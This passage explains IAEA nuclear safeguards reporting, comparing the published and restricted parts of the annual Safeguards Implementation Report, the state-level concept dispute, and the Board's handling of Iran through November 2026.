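The last condition leaves the most room for discretion. It has no number like the 90% chance of finding a dummy can. The IAEA expresses its goals at declared plants as probabilities of detection but describes the effort to find undeclared activities only "in more general terms". It's hard to see how it could do otherwise, because nobody knows how many hidden plants exist or what share of them a search would find. But two competent groups could look at the same file and disagree about whether the search was sufficient.

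The Belfer Center analysis objects to the wording for a similar reason. The Secretariat knows that it found no indication of undeclared material, and it infers from this that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities." The Safeguards Statement gives both the finding and the inference, so a careful reader can tell them apart, but newspapers usually repeat only the inference. The analysis also warns that in most cases the IAEA can't give specific assurance that nobody is working on weapon design, some of which needs no nuclear material.

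The Secretariat drew its first broader conclusions for 1999, covering two states. Other states have waited years. Morocco already had both agreements in 2019 but first received the broader conclusion for 2024, according to the IAEA. According to a 2026 EU statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 63 states with both agreements were still waiting.

If the Secretariat is confident that a state has no hidden nuclear plants, the state can expect fewer or less intensive inspections at its declared plants. For example, the Secretariat can check spent fuel less often, because stolen spent fuel is of little use to a state without a plant to extract the plutonium. This saves the IAEA money and the operators trouble. But if the Secretariat is wrong, it has both missed the hidden plants and relaxed its checks on the material they would need.

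The Secretariat draws the broader conclusion afresh each year, so a state can lose it by, for example, blocking a visit or leaving a serious question unanswered. One state, apparently Libya, lost it for 2019. Losing it isn't a formal accusation. In the Safeguards Statement, the Secretariat puts the state in the group whose evaluations "remained ongoing", which also includes states that have never had the broader conclusion, and still reports that the state's declared material remained in peaceful activities.

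### The dispute over the state-level concept

For years, inspectors worked largely from a checklist, the Safeguards Criteria, which took effect in 1991. It set out what they should do at each kind of plant, and two countries with similar plants could expect similar inspections. The Secretariat gave the criteria to member states so that they could judge the procedures for themselves.

In 2001 the IAEA began writing separate plans for individual states that had the broader conclusion. It later called the general idea the "state-level concept", and in 2010 it began developing it further for all states. Under this concept, the evaluation group works out how each state could get material for a bomb and focuses inspections on those routes.

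The 2014 document gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The country could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. Ordinary inspections could detect the missing uranium and the misuse of the reactor. To find the two hidden sites, the Secretariat might take environmental samples at research centres, study the country's scientific publications and use the access granted by an additional protocol. The Secretariat counts a route as plausible if the country could use it to get a significant quantity of weapon-usable material within five years.

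By 2012 several states were objecting that nobody had clearly described the concept to them or given the Board a chance to discuss it. They had reason to be uneasy, because they could read the old checklist but a state can't see even its own new plan, which is internal. Some feared that the Secretariat would reach biased or political conclusions. The Belfer Center analysis reports three Russian objections: that the Secretariat might judge states subjectively, that it lacked reliable protection against forged information, and that other governments shouldn't be giving it intelligence. Worry about forged or mistaken intelligence was understandable after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed false claims about weapons programs there.

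The Secretariat's first report to the Board, in August 2013, raised more questions than it answered. Six technical meetings followed in 2014, and the supplementary document came out in August of that year. In it, the IAEA promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties and that material accounting would stay at the core of safeguards. It also said that analyzing routes to a bomb didn't involve judging whether a state intended to build one.

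It also limited the state-specific factors to six:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion already drawn
2. the state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities
3. the capabilities of the national or regional accounting system
4. the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections
5. the state's cooperation with the IAEA
6. the IAEA's past experience in the state

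A closed list is a real concession because it excludes things like a government's ideology or alliances. The first two factors are mostly factual. Cooperation is much harder to score, because a state may reply slowly either to hide something or because its office is understaffed.

On intelligence, the Secretariat replied that the "overwhelming majority" of its information came from states' own reports and its own work, and that it checked everything else before acting on it. The first point doesn't help much, because a single document can start an investigation that lasts for years, however many routine entries the database also contains.

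The Belfer Center analysis gives a better answer, which is that if a tip names a place, inspectors can go and look, and an innocent state should want them to. This works well for a tip about a secret enrichment hall, but less well for documents that supposedly describe computer studies of a bomb, because there may be nothing left to visit. Iran said for years that hostile states had forged evidence of this sort against it. The Secretariat replied that the material came from several countries and matched what it had learned independently, but the Secretariat took nearly a decade to deliver its final assessment.

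In 2015 the IAEA's General Conference adopted a resolution that allowed the work to continue, provided that the Secretariat kept strictly to existing agreements and consulted each state about its plan. The Secretariat had 53 plans in 2014. By the end of 2019 it had developed them for 131 states with comprehensive agreements. Those 131 held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements.

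In *IAEA Safeguards*, Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) described renewed challenges to the agency's authority to verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. They recommended more openness and consultation, but also wanted the Secretariat and member states to rebut baseless legal claims.

### Where American and Russian experts agreed

In 2019 and 2020 the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow brought together former diplomats, former IAEA officials and other specialists to discuss safeguards. They produced four joint papers. The organisers had expected a split between Americans and Russians but found wide agreement. Where participants disagreed, former IAEA officials often sided with each other, regardless of nationality, against former officials of national governments. None of the participants represented a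 government, so their agreement didn't commit Moscow or Washington, but it suggests that safeguards methods were less divisive than the quarrels in Vienna implied.

They agreed that the IAEA could use intelligence and open sources to decide where to look, but that its conclusions should rest on its own safeguards activities and never on a political guess about a state's intentions. If the agency acted on signs of undeclared work, it should thoroughly describe the information behind its conclusions to the Board and be ready to defend that information.

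In their paper on the state-level concept, Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley also criticized the way evaluation groups list plausible routes to a bomb. Each list depends on the group's estimate of how fast a state could acquire technology it lacks. One group might estimate four years and another six, so a route would be on one list but not the other. Bytchkov and Cooley wanted a standard method for these estimates and measurable targets for inspection effort. They noted that nobody outside the Secretariat had assessed how well the plans worked. The Secretariat had begun a project in 2019 to improve the plans, which was to include better-defined targets.

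In their paper on conclusions, Mark Hibbs, Vladimir Kuchinov, Laura Rockwood and Alexander Tuzov found that the Secretariat's documents didn't explain in detail how evaluation groups avoid error and bias. The Secretariat already had internal guidance on nearly every step, and they argued that it could describe this guidance to member states because the procedures weren't particularly sensitive. That seems right, since a government could learn how a group weighs conflicting evidence without learning anything about, say, Japan's plutonium.

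Hibbs and colleagues also wanted the Secretariat to be more open about doubt, as it had once been. Some early annual reports cautioned that their conclusions weren't absolute. The statement for 1991, written after the discoveries in Iraq, warned that states could break their agreements without the IAEA noticing, particularly at undeclared sites. In 2002 the Secretariat told the Board that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. Hibbs and colleagues suggested repeating this in the annual reports.

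Several participants wanted to bring back the Safeguards Technical Report, a classified companion to the annual report that the IAEA had dropped some years earlier. Bytchkov and Cooley went further and asked for reports on how well the Secretariat had met its goals in each state and how well the state had met its obligations. Some of this may be possible under paragraph 5 of the model agreement, without new treaties. But it would mean telling 35 governments where inspections had fallen short, which would also help a state that wanted to cheat.

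## The annual report, published and restricted parts compared

Every spring, the Secretariat sends member governments the Safeguards Implementation Report, which includes a little about where inspections fell short. The public gets only the opening part, less than a quarter of the pages. The full 2019 report leaked, as the 2012 report had, so anyone can check what the public part for 2019 leaves out.

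### From Vienna to the public

The Secretariat spends the first three months of each year reviewing its evaluations of individual states from the previous year, and the annual report follows around the end of April. The Board discusses it in June. With the 2019 report, the IAEA invited the Board to "take note" of the whole document and to authorise the release of its first two sections. Taking note means acknowledging receipt without voting on whether the report is right, so the conclusions remain the Secretariat's.

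The release is now routine. In June 2026 Australia's delegate asked the Board to make the two sections of the 2025 report public (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026, *Agenda item 5(c)*), and the IAEA published them that month. Delegates also discuss the report fairly freely. At the same meeting, Australia and the European Union both described the Secretariat's conclusions about Iran, and they put their statements online.

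The first of the two published sections is the Safeguards Statement, which took up less than two pages in 2019. It gives the number of states that received each conclusion. The second, called the Background, lists those states by name and has short passages on Syria, Iran and North Korea, some general remarks about difficulties, and the total spent on safeguards. The other seventy or so pages go only to member states. They include results for each group of states, the difficulties in more detail, the estimated cost of safeguards in each state, and two appendices of data.

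The published part doesn't give any individual state's stock of nuclear material. This is probably why the IAEA can release it with only the Board's approval, without asking about 190 governments for the consent that paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires.

### The standard sentences

The Secretariat uses a standard sentence for each kind of agreement. The table's 2024 figures come from the IAEA and from Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, except for the 31, which is the remainder after subtracting the other groups. The 2025 figures come from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026), which briefed the Japanese public on the new statement.

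| Agreement | Conclusion | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol, evaluation ongoing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Comprehensive, without additional protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 44 | 31 | 32 |
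| The same, for Iran in 2025 | As above for some plants, no conclusion for others | – | – | 1 |
| Comprehensive, with original small quantities protocol | No conclusion (since the change of policy) | – | 15 | 11 |
| Item-specific | The listed material, plants and items remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary offer | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as agreed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

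None of these sentences comes with a margin of error or a list of checks that inspectors missed. Japan, for example, has received the best conclusion every year since 2003. According to the restricted part of the 2019 report, by the end of that year inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the nuclear material that was at Fukushima Daiichi at the time of the 2011 accident. The material they still couldn't reach was at the three damaged reactors. Cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice visits would have shown if anyone was taking it away, so the conclusion is reasonable. But someone who reads only that "all nuclear material" in Japan remained in peaceful activities would probably assume that inspectors had checked all of it.

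The sentence for states whose evaluation is "ongoing" covers very different cases. In 2019 the group included Iran, Iraq, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Vanuatu. Many states in the group are probably there because of late paperwork. Sixteen states with an additional protocol had never sent their first declaration under it, and most or all of them must have been in this group. That figure is in the restricted part, so a public reader can't tell whether a state lacks the staff to fill in the forms or is avoiding questions.

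A reader who doesn't know how narrow the agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan are might think "remained in peaceful activities" describes their whole nuclear programs.

On its own, the sentence for the five nuclear-weapon states doesn't show whether any state took material out of safeguards, because it contains an "or". In the Background for 2019, the Secretariat added that there had been no withdrawals from the selected plants in France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but it didn't mention China. This seems to mean that China withdrew some material that year, as its agreement allows, though the Secretariat didn't say so directly or give an amount.

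In 2019 the Secretariat could draw no conclusion for ten parties to the NPT that had no comprehensive agreement in force, such as Micronesia and Somalia. By 2025 only three such states remained. It couldn't draw a conclusion for North Korea either, but it published about a page on the country. In 2019 it saw no sign that the older reactor at Yongbyon was running, but it saw signs of activity at the enrichment plant there and of a cooling system test for a new reactor. The public can therefore read more about North Korea's nuclear sites than about those of almost any country that admits inspectors, although North Korea has admitted none since 2009. The Secretariat monitors North Korea through satellite images and open sources, which don't raise the same confidentiality problem as an inspector's notes.

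### How Syria got a clean sentence

The Secretariat found no problems with Syria's declared material for 2019 after inspecting a small research reactor near Damascus and one location in the city.

The suspected reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed, didn't affect this conclusion because Syria had never declared it. In June 2011 the Board had called on Syria to remedy its non-compliance and give the IAEA access to the sites, people and information it needed.

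The published Background covers both Syria's declared material and the suspected reactor, a few lines apart. The Safeguards Statement doesn't mention Syria by name, but includes it among the 44 states with declared material in peaceful use.

The omission is a little odd, because the Background also explains that the Secretariat looks for signs of undeclared material or activities in such states and would need to include any it found in the Statement. A "very likely" undeclared reactor sounds like such a sign. The Secretariat could answer that the Statement covers one year, that the building was destroyed long before 2019, and that it had already reported the matter to the Board. The sentence would still give a neighbour of Syria very little reassurance, since it concerns the part of Syria's nuclear program that worried people least.

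### Difficulties with and without numbers

In the published part of the 2019 report, the Secretariat lists four kinds of difficulty with states and their national authorities. The restricted part covers the same four in several pages and includes numbers.

| Published difficulty | Some of what members also learn |
|---|---|
| Information for the IAEA | 23 states with an additional protocol sent no declarations under it in 2019, and 18 sent them very late |
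| Access for inspectors | Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared plants, and five others didn't provide timely access or the equipment and services inspectors needed |
| Technical quality of national accounting | Authorities in 20 states with nuclear plants had limited ability to check what operators told them |
| Cooperation and logistics | The IAEA had to make extra efforts to get answers or support from 21 states, and had customs trouble with 14% of equipment shipments outside the EU |

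The most serious item on the list concerns the three states that kept inspectors out of parts of their plants. Their authorities said these areas held no nuclear material. The IAEA wanted to check but couldn't, so it was unable to verify that the plants contained no undeclared material. One of the three cases was resolved during 2019, and the Secretariat reported significant progress on the others.

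It didn't name the three, even to member states, or tell them whether any of the three had the broader conclusion. If one did, the Secretariat declared itself satisfied about the whole country even though inspectors couldn't enter part of a declared plant there. It may have had good grounds for that, such as satellite images or samples taken nearby, but member governments have no way to find out.

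In 2019, the accounts at 21 accounting areas showed statistical problems. Either the gap in the books was larger than chance would easily explain, the operator's figures differed from the inspectors', a shipper's figures differed from a receiver's, or the errors kept falling in the same direction. The Secretariat blamed biased or poor measurements and bad bookkeeping, and found no sign of diversion. This is plausible, since a badly calibrated scale would produce such a pattern. But someone stealing material would also want the discrepancies blamed on measurement error, so it matters how the Secretariat ruled out theft, and the passage doesn't explain that.

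Some states also made it harder for inspectors to travel. About a tenth of states caused visa problems. Around a fifth refused or delayed some of the inspectors the IAEA proposed, or accepted only a few. This leaves the IAEA with fewer people it can send at short notice.

After describing these problems, the Secretariat says in both parts that it found nothing that "in its judgement" gave rise to a proliferation concern. Member states can compare this assurance with the size of the problems, but the public knows only that "some" national authorities had "issues".

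The published part names countries when it covers the agreements themselves. In 2019 it listed all 32 states that still had the original version of the small quantities protocol. These agreements are public, so listing them reveals nothing confidential, whereas the IAEA knows that a state refused access only because its inspectors went there.

### What members can look up by country

Appendix I of the full report combines the data for all states. Appendix II gives the data for each state separately, including the amounts of nuclear material under safeguards, the number of plants, the inspections carried out and the effort they took. It also covers each state's accounting reports and its declarations under the additional protocol.

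This qualifies the earlier example of the plant with 412 kg of plutonium. A member government would see national figures for that country as well as the world total. If the country had only one large nuclear plant, those figures could come close to revealing the plant's stock, depending on how finely the table divides the material.

The appendix also helps members identify some of the states that are counted but not named. Its table has data on each state's declarations, so members can probably work out which states were late with them. The table has no column for restricted access, so the three states that restricted it remain unidentified.

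### Libya, Sevastopol and two footnotes

The first page of the full 2019 report says that one state which used to have the broader conclusion didn't get it that year. It doesn't name the state. On the leaked copy, a reader has typed "LIBYA" beside the sentence.

The published Background lists Libya among the 62 states whose evaluation was ongoing, with a reference to footnote 41, but the text of that footnote is on a later page, in the restricted part. According to the footnote, Libya had declared some nuclear material at one location under its additional protocol, and the IAEA still couldn't verify what had become of it. The footnote doesn't give the location, the amount or the kind of material.

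The Board had agreed to release only the pages before the one with the note. Unless the IAEA moved the note forward when it prepared the public version, public readers saw the number 41 without an explanation. By comparing the 2018 and 2019 lists, they could still learn that Libya had lost the conclusion, but not whether the cause was a civil war, a missed deadline or a missing drum of uranium.

Ukraine's problem was less visible. Footnote 35 concerns a research reactor and a smaller nuclear assembly at a university in Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Inspectors had planned to visit the site in 2019 but didn't, although it held declared nuclear material. The Secretariat reviewed all its other information on Ukraine, found no cause for concern, and still drew the broader conclusion.

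In the leaked copy, this footnote belongs to a paragraph in the restricted part, and Ukraine's name in the published list has no marker. The public would therefore have had no reason to suspect that inspectors had missed a visit. The IAEA may have withheld the footnote because it describes the Sevastopol university as Ukraine's, which Russia disputes. Secrecy about reactor technology can't be the reason, since the footnote contains no information about it.

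Libya and Ukraine both had declared material that the IAEA couldn't check that year, but only Libya lost the broader conclusion. The difference may be justified, since footnote 41 describes a "continued inability" to verify, while footnote 35 describes one missed visit. But the Secretariat didn't tell members how long a gap in its knowledge must last, or how much material it must involve, before a state loses the conclusion.

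### The results for 2025

The number of states with the broader conclusion stayed at 75 for 2025, and Ukraine was among the 63 still waiting for it. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, the European Union (2026) regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine, and blamed conditions outside Ukraine's control that kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

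Iran got a sentence of its own. Military strikes hit several of its nuclear plants in June 2025. For the plants they didn't affect, the Secretariat concluded as usual that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. For some of the others it drew no conclusion, because inspectors couldn't verify the material there, which included highly enriched uranium. It called this a proliferation concern. The result was no surprise to Tehran, since the IAEA (2026) had warned in a letter that January that without declarations and access it couldn't rule out diversion. (The Secretariat covers Iran in much more detail in separate reports to the Board.)

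Syria's suspected reactor was undeclared, so it had no effect on the annual report's standard sentence about declared material. Iran, by contrast, had declared its enriched uranium, and inspectors had verified it before the strikes. When inspectors lost track of it, the Secretariat could no longer use that sentence. A state that declares a stockpile and then shuts inspectors out therefore does worse in the report than one that never declares its plant.

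The outcomes for material that inspectors couldn't reach have ranged widely:

- Japan kept the broader conclusion with melted fuel that nobody could measure.
- Ukraine kept it in 2019 after a missed visit to a research reactor, but didn't have it in 2025, when the war kept inspectors from some of its material.
- Libya lost it over material at a single location.
- Iran got no conclusion at all for the material in question.

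This ranking makes sense if the Secretariat considers how likely it is that someone took the material and how quickly they could make a weapon from it. Fuel inside a wrecked reactor under constant surveillance is then about the least worrying case, and highly enriched uranium that inspectors can't see is about the most worrying. The standard sentences don't include this reasoning, so readers have to infer it.

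### Why small states lost their conclusions

In 2019 the Secretariat still drew a conclusion for states with an original small quantities protocol. It listed Bhutan, Yemen and Saudi Arabia, for example, among the countries whose declared material had remained in peaceful activities. But it had no initial reports or inspections to draw on, so it was almost bound to find "no indication of diversion".

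The IAEA had stopped drawing these conclusions by its report for 2024. It explained that it could do little to verify anything in such states, and that a long time had passed since the Board decided in 2005 to replace the old text. The Secretariat had decided that a lack of information should no longer count as a clean result, and the change had little to do with new evidence about any of the states.

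This made the reporting more honest, and it may also have had a practical effect. From 2013 to 2019, about two states a year gave up the old text. The number that still had it fell from 32 at the end of 2019 to 15 in the 2024 report, and four more states gave it up during 2025. The IAEA was also urging and helping states to switch, so the loss of the conclusion can't explain the whole decline. But a government that had ignored the IAEA's letters for years might well respond once its name disappeared from the list of countries in good standing.

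### What members used to learn about missed goals

Olli Heinonen, the former safeguards chief whom Iran accused of breaching confidentiality, thinks the full report has become less useful even to members. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), he compared the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 and found that the Secretariat had gradually stopped telling members how often inspectors met their goals.

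In 2000 inspectors had two goals at each plant. The quantity goal required enough checking to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal required visits frequent enough to notice a sudden diversion. The Secretariat recorded each goal as fully met, partly met or not met. The threshold for "partly met" on timeliness was 70% of the scheduled checks, so a plant due for monthly checks could get that rating with nine out of twelve, but eight counted as "not met".

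The report for 2000 gave results for each type of plant, while the report for 2010 gave a single figure for "objectives met" and divided the states into groups. The table shows the largest group, which consists of states with the broader conclusion and the lighter inspections that come with it.

| Type of plant | Quantity goal fully met, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 (largest group) |
|---|---|---|
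| Power reactors | 86% | 93% |
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 23 of 31 |
| Other | 92% | 95% |

(Heinonen's row for power reactors in 2000 adds up to 184 plants, although he gives the total as 182. He lists 158 full successes, and 156 would fit both the total and the 86%.)

The two columns show that the IAEA quite often fell short of its own goals at the plants that matter most for making a bomb. In 2000, it missed the quantity goal entirely at three of nine enrichment plants. Heinonen stresses that missing a goal isn't evidence of diversion. A camera may have failed, or an operator may have moved fuel before inspectors arrived. Because the columns measure different things, they don't show whether inspections got better or worse.

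The 2000 report also gave separate results for material that someone could use in a weapon without enriching or irradiating it first. Fifty-eight plants had such material in fresh form, without the intense radiation that makes spent fuel hard to handle. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 93% of them and partly met it at 2%, which leaves about three plants where they didn't meet it at all. The Secretariat explained each failure without naming the plant or the country. By 2010 the report no longer included the separate results or the explanations.

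The 2015 report gave no results for any goals, but members could still see how much work inspectors did. For example, at enrichment plants in states without an additional protocol, inspectors spent 433 person-days in 2010 and 1,707 in 2015. Most of the increase was probably in Iran. A diplomat could tell that the IAEA was doing about four times as much inspection work at these plants, but not whether it was meeting its goals. Heinonen noticed that the reports had meanwhile come to include more financial information, so members learned more about what safeguards cost even as they learned less about how well safeguards worked.

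He accepts that part of the change had an innocent explanation. The old figures came from a common checklist, and when the IAEA moved to plans for individual states, a single percentage for all of them became harder to interpret. But he points out that internal guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness. If so, the Secretariat knows how often it meets them and could report it. In 2019 it was testing new performance targets for seven states, which might eventually give it something more current to publish.

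### Whether to publish the whole report

Heinonen asks only that the Secretariat show how its conclusions follow from its inspections, while still protecting confidential information. He argues mainly that assurance isn't credible unless others can see that the IAEA met its own standards. That argument applies to the public as well as to governments. An outsider who reads that a country's material remained in peaceful activities would want to know whether inspectors made all their planned visits or half of them.

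Leaks further weaken the case for secrecy, since more than 170 governments receive the full report and their copies can't all be expected to stay private. The passages on difficulties name almost no one, and telling the public that customs officers had delayed 14% of shipments seems unlikely to reveal a commercial secret.

Appendix II is different because it gives amounts of nuclear material for each state, which the IAEA could publish only with that state's consent. Getting consent from every government would be slow, and a single refusal would leave an obvious gap.

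Totals can also reveal information about individual places. In 2010 inspectors evaluated eight enrichment plants in states that had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, and met their objectives at six. Very few countries in that group enriched uranium, so a reader could narrow the two failures down to a handful of places, and a government planning to cheat might learn where inspectors were struggling.

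Publicity might also make states less cooperative. The Secretariat settled one of the three access disputes in 2019 without naming anybody, and that government might have refused to compromise if newspapers had reported the dispute. Readers could also misunderstand the figures. A newspaper could fairly have run the headline "UN inspectors fail at one in seven reactors" for the 2000 figures, which would have frightened people for no good reason.

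These are good arguments for withholding Appendix II and any figure that covers only two or three countries, but much weaker ones for withholding the rest. The Secretariat could publish the passages on difficulties almost unchanged and resume publishing the results for goals, with the smallest groups merged. But it needs the Board's permission to publish anything, and the Board's 35 governments probably include some of the roughly one-fifth of states that restrict which inspectors they will accept. Those governments would be voting on whether to publicise their own behaviour.

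## Reports to the Board on named states

Most countries appear in the annual report only as a name in a list. The Secretariat also sends the Board separate reports on a few countries, notably Iran. These may state the size of a uranium stock to the nearest 100 grams, name the tunnels where it was last stored, and quote the government's letters about it. The reports are restricted, so the public sees them officially only if the Board agrees to release them.

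### How a state gets its own report

No rule sets a threshold for when the Director General reports to the Board on a state. He must tell the Board if inspectors report non-compliance, and he can write to it about anything else that seems serious enough. For example, he wrote to the Board on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear plants. The Board can also ask for a single report or for one before every meeting, and the Security Council can ask for reports too.

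The Board decides by vote which states get regular reports, so the reports cover states that worry enough governments, not necessarily those with the largest gaps in their records. Member states learned about Libya's unverified material in 2019, for example, from a footnote.

A separate report doesn't always lead to a finding of non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without declaring it, and the Director General reported this to the Board. The Board expressed concern but made no such finding.

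### From a report to the Security Council

The Secretariat usually circulates a report about a week before the Board meets. The Board then debates it in closed session. Any member can propose a resolution, which passes if more governments vote for it than against it. No member has a veto.

The model comprehensive agreement gives the Board two powers it can use without a finding of non-compliance, which would mean that the state has broken its agreement. Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification and demand that the state take it without delay. Under paragraph 19, it can find that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, and report this to the UN. Before doing so, it must consider how much assurance past inspections provided and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

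The Board has little power to punish a state. It can cut off IAEA assistance and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

Iran has been through nearly all of these steps since 2024:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Board decides that certain actions by Iran are essential and urgent |
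| 21 November 2024 | The Board asks for a full assessment of possible undeclared material |
| 31 May 2025 | The Director General delivers it |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance and finds that the IAEA can't verify non-diversion |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board asks for a report before every quarterly meeting and lists what it must contain |
| 10 June 2026 | The Board demands access and an account of Iran's uranium |
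| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The Director General reports that he can't conclude that there has been no diversion |

The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but doesn't set a deadline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006. After its most recent finding against Iran, the Board waited almost fifteen months. In June 2026, a year after that finding, it stopped short of a referral, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

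Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the September resolution. It passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). An Iranian spokesman replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance. The attacks may explain why Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed plants, but they can't explain the Board's original finding, which came the day before they began and concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared sites.

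The referral gave the Security Council very little new information, because the Director General had been sending it his reports on Iran since the November 2025 resolution. The referral did formally put the matter before a body that can impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them. Both countries joined Iran in a statement to the Board that November. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the three argued that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats against Iran had ended.

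Press accounts of that Board meeting, which followed the report of 13 November 2026, mention no new resolution. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported from Vienna that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Iranian news agency ABNA titled its account *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. The Board had already made the referral, so it probably had no obvious next step of its own.

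### The assessment of May 2025

The Board's November 2024 request was unusually broad. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, the Board asked for an assessment of undeclared nuclear material "in connection with past and present outstanding issues", based on all available information. It also asked for a full account of how Iran had cooperated.

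The Secretariat had been asking about four undeclared places in Iran: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In the assessment it concluded that the first three had belonged to a secret nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s and used some undeclared material. It wrote that until Iran helped resolve these issues, it couldn't give assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful.

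Members couldn't have learned this from the annual report's standard sentences. The report for 2024 still listed Iran, as earlier reports had listed Syria, among the states whose declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance twelve days after receiving the assessment. The diplomats on the Board therefore relied heavily on a document whose underlying evidence most of them had never seen.

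### Why the Board began listing what it wanted to know

The dispute over how much detail such reports should contain dated from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in January 2016, and the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran lapsed. In its first report under the deal, that February, the Secretariat no longer gave the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock and reported only that it hadn't exceeded the deal's limit of 300 kg.

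Critics, including the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, complained that outsiders could no longer check for themselves whether Iran was keeping to the deal. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, answered that the old reports were based on the old resolutions, and that the new reports differed because their basis had changed. He considered them detailed enough.

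Amano had a reasonable legal case, because paragraph 5 of the model agreement allows the Secretariat to give the Board only what is necessary. But "under 300 kg" could mean 290 kg or 30 kg, and the difference would matter to a government estimating how fast Iran could build a weapon. By February 2017 the Secretariat was reporting the figure, 101.7 kg.

For years afterwards, the Secretariat wrote two sets of reports on Iran, one on its safeguards agreement and another on the deal. The second set included cost estimates. In one of the last, the IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying the deal and Iran's additional protocol at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

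The deal's reporting arrangements ended in September 2025, when, in the Board's view, the old Security Council resolutions came back into force. Iran considers their return "null and void". In its November 2025 resolution, GOV/2025/71, the Board specified the details it wanted instead of leaving them to the Director General as before. It asked for the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium, and for Iran's centrifuge inventories. The Secretariat had already reported the quantities and enrichment levels eight days earlier, so the resolution mostly ensured that it would keep reporting them.

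Iran responded the same day by ending the Cairo agreement, a September 2025 arrangement with the IAEA on how inspections would resume. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Iran's foreign minister blaming the resolution for disrupting cooperation. But Iranian officials had already called the agreement void, and while it was in force Iran had not given inspectors reports on the bombed plants or access to them. The resolution therefore probably disrupted cooperation less than Iran claimed.

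### The figures for Iran's uranium

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 12 November, gives this estimate of Iran's enriched uranium:

| Kind of uranium | Amount on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
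| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

The first four rows are uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas. Governments worry most about the uranium in the 60% row. Those 440.9 kg contain up to 0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon, called a significant quantity, is 25 kg, so Iran had enough for about ten.

According to a footnote, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The Secretariat estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's reports and from how the plants had run before. This is useful candour, and it's more than members get about most countries, but the Secretariat doesn't give a margin of error for the estimate.

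The table also shows how a precise figure can mislead. The Secretariat repeated the same amounts in February and June 2026 because it had nothing newer. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the November 2026 report still listed 440.9 kg at 60%, along with 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, which is the sum of the table's first three rows. By then inspectors hadn't seen the stock for seventeen months, and some of it could have been under rubble.

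The Secretariat had even less to report on centrifuges, because since February 2021 Iran had kept inspectors out of the workshops that make them. When the Board requested an inventory, the Secretariat could only write that it had no information.

### Tunnels, trucks and letters

Of these reports, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, reveals the most about places. It lists all 22 nuclear plants that Iran had declared, grouped by what happened to them in the attacks of June 2025. The attacks hit eight plants, seven of which had contained nuclear material, and missed thirteen. The remaining one is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day but cancelled their visit when the attacks began, and the Secretariat still didn't know exactly where the plant was when the report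 was issued.

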